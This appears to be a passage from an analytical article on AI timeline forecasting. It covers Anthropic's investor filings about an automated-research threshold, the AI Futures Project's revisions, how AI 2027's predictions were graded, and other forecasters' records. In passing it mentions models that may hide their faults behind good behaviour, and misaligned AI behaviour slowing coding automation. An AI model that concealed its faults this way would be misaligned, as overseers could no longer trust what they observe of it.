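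If Anthropic was catching up to its rivals, the acceleration matters less for predicting when any company will reach SAR, and it might end once Anthropic has adopted its rivals' ideas. By October, though, Anthropic had internal models better than any it had released, so catching up would be a less convincing explanation for further fast progress.

How much a forecast should change depends on whether the overall pace is 1.4× or 1.9×. With AI responsible for 80 percent of the speed-up, an overall pace of 1.4× means an AI-driven pace of about 1.3×, the top of the range that Greenblatt had expected. The lower figure would have given the AI Futures Project far less reason to revise its dates. So the forecasts that changed most depend on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen, or at least on the assumption that this evidence supports the higher figure.

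### Anthropic's statements to investors

While METR worked on the assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and revised its account of the threshold twice in two weeks. Zinner compared the three versions. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company said it had not designated any current model as over the threshold.

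On 10 November, Anthropic removed that sentence and said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this determination on the overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had seen from current ones.

The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders expected the acceleration to continue, because a false statement to investors can bring legal penalties. However, a company selling shares also has reason to disclose every serious risk. Anthropic didn't name the future models in the filing or give the size or timing of the acceleration it expected. METR saw forecasts for those models, but Anthropic redacted the forecasts too.

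McCandlish had promised an analysis "in the coming weeks" that would cover the speed of progress and where Anthropic stood against its policy. When Zinner wrote on 12 November, Anthropic had not separately announced in its newsroom that it had met the threshold, and it had said in its filing that further reports would follow. Anthropic could make its analysis much more useful to forecasters by stating the pace it expects for a specific date, so that they could later compare that pace with what happened.

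Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures that could slow its research, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security was exempt.

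The forecasts of SAR in 2027 assume that nobody slows down much on purpose, and these measures are too small to change that assumption. Anthropic finished the three unreleased models about six weeks apart. Even if all research stopped during the waiting period, the cycle would lengthen only to eight weeks, and in practice staff can keep using the previous model. The six-week delay was also partly known already, since the October filing had mentioned a postponement of more than a month. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original date and can't observe when pre-training starts, so a forecaster who adds six weeks to her dates is again relying on Anthropic's account.

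## How forecasts based on such evidence have fared

No company has announced an Automated Coder (AC) or anything beyond it, and most forecasters' median dates are still in the future, so nobody can say yet whose dates were right. But forecasters' past revisions are public, and several sets of short-range predictions about benchmarks, risk ratings and revenue can now be checked.

### The AI Futures Project's medians

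Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. His median fell to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022, and it didn't change for two years. By AGI, the group means roughly what it now calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The table starts when the group published *AI 2027*.

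| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | No very fast progress in 2025; errors in the group's model; METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Events slower than in *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
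| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | little changed | New methods; a narrower question |

The April 2026 dates are the January dates minus a year and a half, the amount by which the AI Futures Project said its medians had moved. Kokotajlo's August date comes from a reader's comment on the project's site.

Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, overstated how much the group's timelines had lengthened. They compared 2027, which had been the group's most likely year, with later medians or with its new model's output. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. The median is later than the most likely year because these distributions have a long tail of late dates.

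Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and then two years earlier, so by August 2026 it was almost back where it had started. The same reader noted that between the last two forecasts, the median moved earlier, but his chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 fell from 25 to 23 percent and his most likely year moved from 2027 to 2028. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the group's forecasters put the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 at 35 to 65 percent.

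### How much of the change was new evidence

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model, and its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) analyzes the five-year shift using Eli Lifland's median parameters. With these, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat stronger than full coding automation, and the new one gave December 2031.

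| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Time horizons at 80 percent success had grown more slowly than assumed | 0.6 years later |
| Other parameter estimates | about 0.4 years later |
| Less help from AI before it can automate coding | about 2 years later |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments counted as an input | about 1 year later |

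Only the first row is clearly a response to something the group had observed, and even that depended on the choice of measure, because the calculation left out the record Claude Opus 4.5 had just set at 50 percent success. Much of the rest corrected mistakes in the old model. It left out diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the pace of progress forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before it could automate coding.

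Lifland had partly protected himself against such mistakes. In April 2025 the model's output for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he set his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to have faults he hadn't found. He adjusted the new model's AC date the same way, from late 2030 to mid-2032. The second adjustment looks less successful so far, since three months later he moved his median to mid-2030.

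The April 2026 revision was based much more on evidence. METR's time horizons had kept doubling quickly, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. But about six months of Kokotajlo's change came from lowering the time horizon he thought AC required, which he did because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

In August the AI Futures Project rebuilt the model again, this time around coding uplift, and the dates barely changed. It also began assuming in all its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, it had never settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, though some of its members had been assuming that nobody would. Part of the shift from mid-2029 to November 2028 may therefore come from this slight change in what the group was forecasting.

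Kokotajlo's December forecast also offers a small test of conservation of expected evidence. He wrote that he had private information, would revisit his forecast within a few months, and expected to move towards shorter timelines, yet he kept the model's median. That looks like a breach, although strictly the principle applies to probabilities, and a median can drift a little without breaking it. But he also said in advance that he would shorten his timelines if time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He had thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not. When horizons kept growing, he shortened his timelines as he had said he would.

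Models can also be wrong in the other direction. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, gave a median of 2050. In a retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Scott Alexander credits Cotra with nearly predicting the boom in data centres but finds that she badly underestimated progress in algorithms, at 30 percent a year instead of 200. A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes 26 years at 30 percent, but a little over six at 200 percent. Her figure came mainly from one paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, who had measured progress on an old image-recognition task where most of the easy gains were already gone. Their measurement may have been sound for that task, but algorithms at the frontier were improving much faster.

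### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains enough dated numbers for the group to compare the pace of events with the scenario's. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put the actual pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's. In August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent, and Kokotajlo used 75 percent.

The group converts this pace into a date by lengthening the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. Its examples imply that the scenario reaches AC about 20 months after April 2025. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, AC would take 27 months and arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it would arrive in early 2028. A pace of 70 percent rather than 90 percent would delay AC by about half a year. In February, the group also adjusted for slower expected growth in computing power and staff, which moved the start of the scenario's takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028.

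The percentage depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping the 2025 predictions into categories before averaging gave 58 to 66 percent, but the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because seven of them concerned computing power and those had done well. The group preferred the lower range because it cares more about what AI can do with a given amount of computation. The rise between February and August is not a clean measure of acceleration, because the group had also dropped some older predictions and begun grading AI's help with research separately for public and internal models.

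The grade for coding and research uplift can mislead because the starting value in *AI 2027* was too high. The AI Futures Project wrote the scenario before METR had published its trial. A member of the group explained that its estimate of uplift for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. Measured against that original estimate, uplift appeared not to have grown in almost a year, though the group thought it had grown significantly.

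The qualitative predictions for 2025 were mostly correct. Coding agents became useful but remained unreliable, as predicted. However, the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, while the scenario put the leader three to nine months ahead. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects under state direction, and the group doubted that any leading company had the security the scenario described. The biggest quantitative miss was how much the public would care about AI. Claims about whether the models have the right goals are harder to grade, because a well-behaved model and one that hides its faults may look the same.

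Progress at 65 percent of the scenario's pace was still faster than one member of the group, Lifland, had forecast. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, while his median at publication was 2030, which corresponds to roughly 40 percent of the scenario's pace.

### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

AI Digest, a newsletter and website, ran a larger test of short-range forecasts. Around the end of 2024 it asked 421 people to predict the state of AI a year later, and Epoch AI analysed the answers with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. As a group they expected fast progress, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

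| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating to medium | low | 60% chance | yes |
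| OpenAI raises its biological, chemical and nuclear rating to high | medium | 30% chance | yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating to high | medium | 40% chance | void |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating to medium | low | 65% chance | yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

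The crowd predicted benchmark scores well. Its forecasts were nearly exact for two benchmarks and clearly too high only for SWE-bench Verified. Its RE-Bench forecast may look slightly better than it was, because the best recorded score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested the strongest Claude and GPT models of the time on it.

The four questions about risk ratings depended entirely on what OpenAI wrote in its documents. The persuasion question never resolved, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. The other three can be graded with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The median forecasts score (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) / 3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are far too few to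 judge anyone's skill, but they provide no evidence that this crowd could predict a company's verdicts as well as it predicted test scores.

Some forecasters who gave reasons had expected OpenAI to avoid admitting to dangerous abilities and companies not to publish high scores on Cybench. These fears turned out to be exaggerated, at least in 2025. Forecasters can reasonably suspect that developers understate dangerous capabilities, but they can also overcorrect for this. On biology, the larger error was underestimating the technology itself, since many forecasters did not think a model would soon give real help to people with only basic training.

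The revenue forecast was too low partly because its starting point was out of date. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion relied on an August figure for OpenAI, and by December the three companies' combined revenue was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. Growth at that rate from the correct baseline gives about $22 billion, which leaves most of the gap, because revenue actually grew about 4.8 times.

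People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who didn't, but they were no more accurate overall. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little evidence about which group had the better timelines.

AI progress in 2026 has tended to outpace predictions. In January, Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, listed five tasks that AI had about an 80 percent chance of managing by the end of the year and five with about a 20 percent chance. By mid-August, the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) counted roughly three of the likely tasks as done, including a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It also counted one unlikely task, original mathematics good enough for a top journal, as achieved in spirit. The original probabilities imply about five successes by the end of December, so four by mid-August is about 30 percent ahead of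 an even pace, while the post's own estimate was 30 to 50 percent. Ten predictions are too few for a precise estimate, and the post points out that tasks which are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

### The expert panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record on other questions). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 hours from the superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

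Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate rather than the faster rate since 2024. The Mythos Preview system card, published two weeks before the survey opened, showed the model far above Anthropic's old trend. Benjamin Todd used that card to predict about 6 hours. His estimate was too high by a factor of two, but he correctly predicted a jump, which the panel's median barely allowed for. The median expert also expected an 8-hour horizon by 2030, which is less than one and a half doublings from 3.1 hours.

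The panel's dates for AGI are much later than the AI Futures Project's. FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Accounting for the chance that it doesn't would move the experts' median to the late 2050s, though combining medians this way is approximate.

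The question is about what other panellists will agree on, which only indirectly measures whether AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to revise one report because of an error involving this kind of framing, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, falls between the two groups. On 26 July 2026, its question list showed median forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". On 4 September, a reader of the AI Futures Project's August post gave the latter median as February 2033. These are the latest values cited here, and both readings predate METR's assessment of Anthropic.

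| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | November 2028 | August 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | February 2033 | September 2026 |
| Lifland | TED-AI | about mid-2033 | April 2026 |
| FRI superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | April to May 2026 |
| FRI experts | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | April to May 2026 |

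The experts' conditional median is about 21 years later than Kokotajlo's and 17 years later than Lifland's. FRI's panel has slowly moved towards forecasting greater impact from AI. The experts' average rating of how much AI will have changed society by 2040 rose by 0.2 on a ten-point scale in nine months.

### Why forecasters remain years apart

Some of the gap arises because the forecasts use different milestones. The general system in the Metaculus question must be able to assemble a model car, but TED-AI need not. Wording can matter even more than content. In a 2023 survey of AI academics cited by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation, although the two milestones seem nearly equivalent.

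In April 2026, Lifland explained on the AI Futures Project's site why he and Kokotajlo forecast different dates for an automated coder (AC) despite using the same model and data. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the forecast was June 2028. Changing the doubling time of METR's time horizon from Kokotajlo's 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moved it to October 2028. Then changing the horizon required for AC from 1 year of human work to 125 years moved it to December 2029. So 14 of the 18 months come from a quantity that no system card reports. Lifland thinks an AC has to be more reliable and handle longer tasks than Kokotajlo thinks it must, partly because they count time differently when many people work on something in parallel. More test results would settle the doubling time long before they settled the required horizon.

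Lifland and Kokotajlo also start from different instincts. Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060, partly because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards short timelines, and he still moves his dates later to allow for unknown errors. Kokotajlo gives some weight to a feeling that AC can't be more than five years away, because he thinks his intuition about where things were heading has served him well over the past decade. Someone with a strong prior for slow change, as many of FRI's experts presumably have, would need far more evidence than either of them to forecast 2028.

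Forecasters who agree about benchmarks still disagree about bottlenecks. Lifland worries about a shortage of good training data. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, thinks AI's poor judgement or misaligned behaviour might hold back coding even after its technical skill is sufficient. He cut the model's probability of AC by January 2030 from 70 percent to 60 percent. Kokotajlo thinks AI's inability to learn continuously on the job could plausibly limit it, but suspects that AI could automate much of AI research without overcoming this. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, doubts that benchmark gains are much evidence of how close AGI is.

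For *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR asked 8 AI forecasters and 10 superforecasters what they would expect after several hypothetical results about AI research. If forecasters would draw different conclusions from the same result, waiting for that result won't settle their disagreement.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume no slowdown, while FRI and Metaculus ask when something will happen, whatever governments and companies do. Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and gives a 30 percent chance to a slowdown long enough to rule out that date. Her unconditional probability is 35 percent, and her median date may be years later than 2028. Comparing FRI and Metaculus medians directly with the project's therefore exaggerates the disagreement about technology.

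### Forecasts that have not come due

Forecasters' probabilities for early dates will be tested first, but the results will reveal little about whose forecasts are better. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6 percent chance, using its own, stricter definition. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, the outcome will favour a sceptic who said 1 percent over Redwood by a likelihood ratio of only 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05. It will favour Redwood over anyone who said 50 percent by almost 2 to 1.

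Forecasts for later dates may be hard to score even once those dates arrive. No company will have to choose between its engineers and its AI, so two forecasters could disagree about whether AC has been reached. When a reader raised this with the AI Futures Project, one of its members accepted the criticism and said the alternatives the group had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI coding with its payroll, which outsiders could check if companies published both.

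Deliberate slowdowns can also make forecasts harder to score. Anthropic's delay to its next training run is too short to matter much, but after a year-long pause there would be no outcome to compare with the project's conditional dates, and the forecasters would have to estimate when AC would have arrived without the pause. The project could make those dates easier to score by stating now how long a delay must be to void them.
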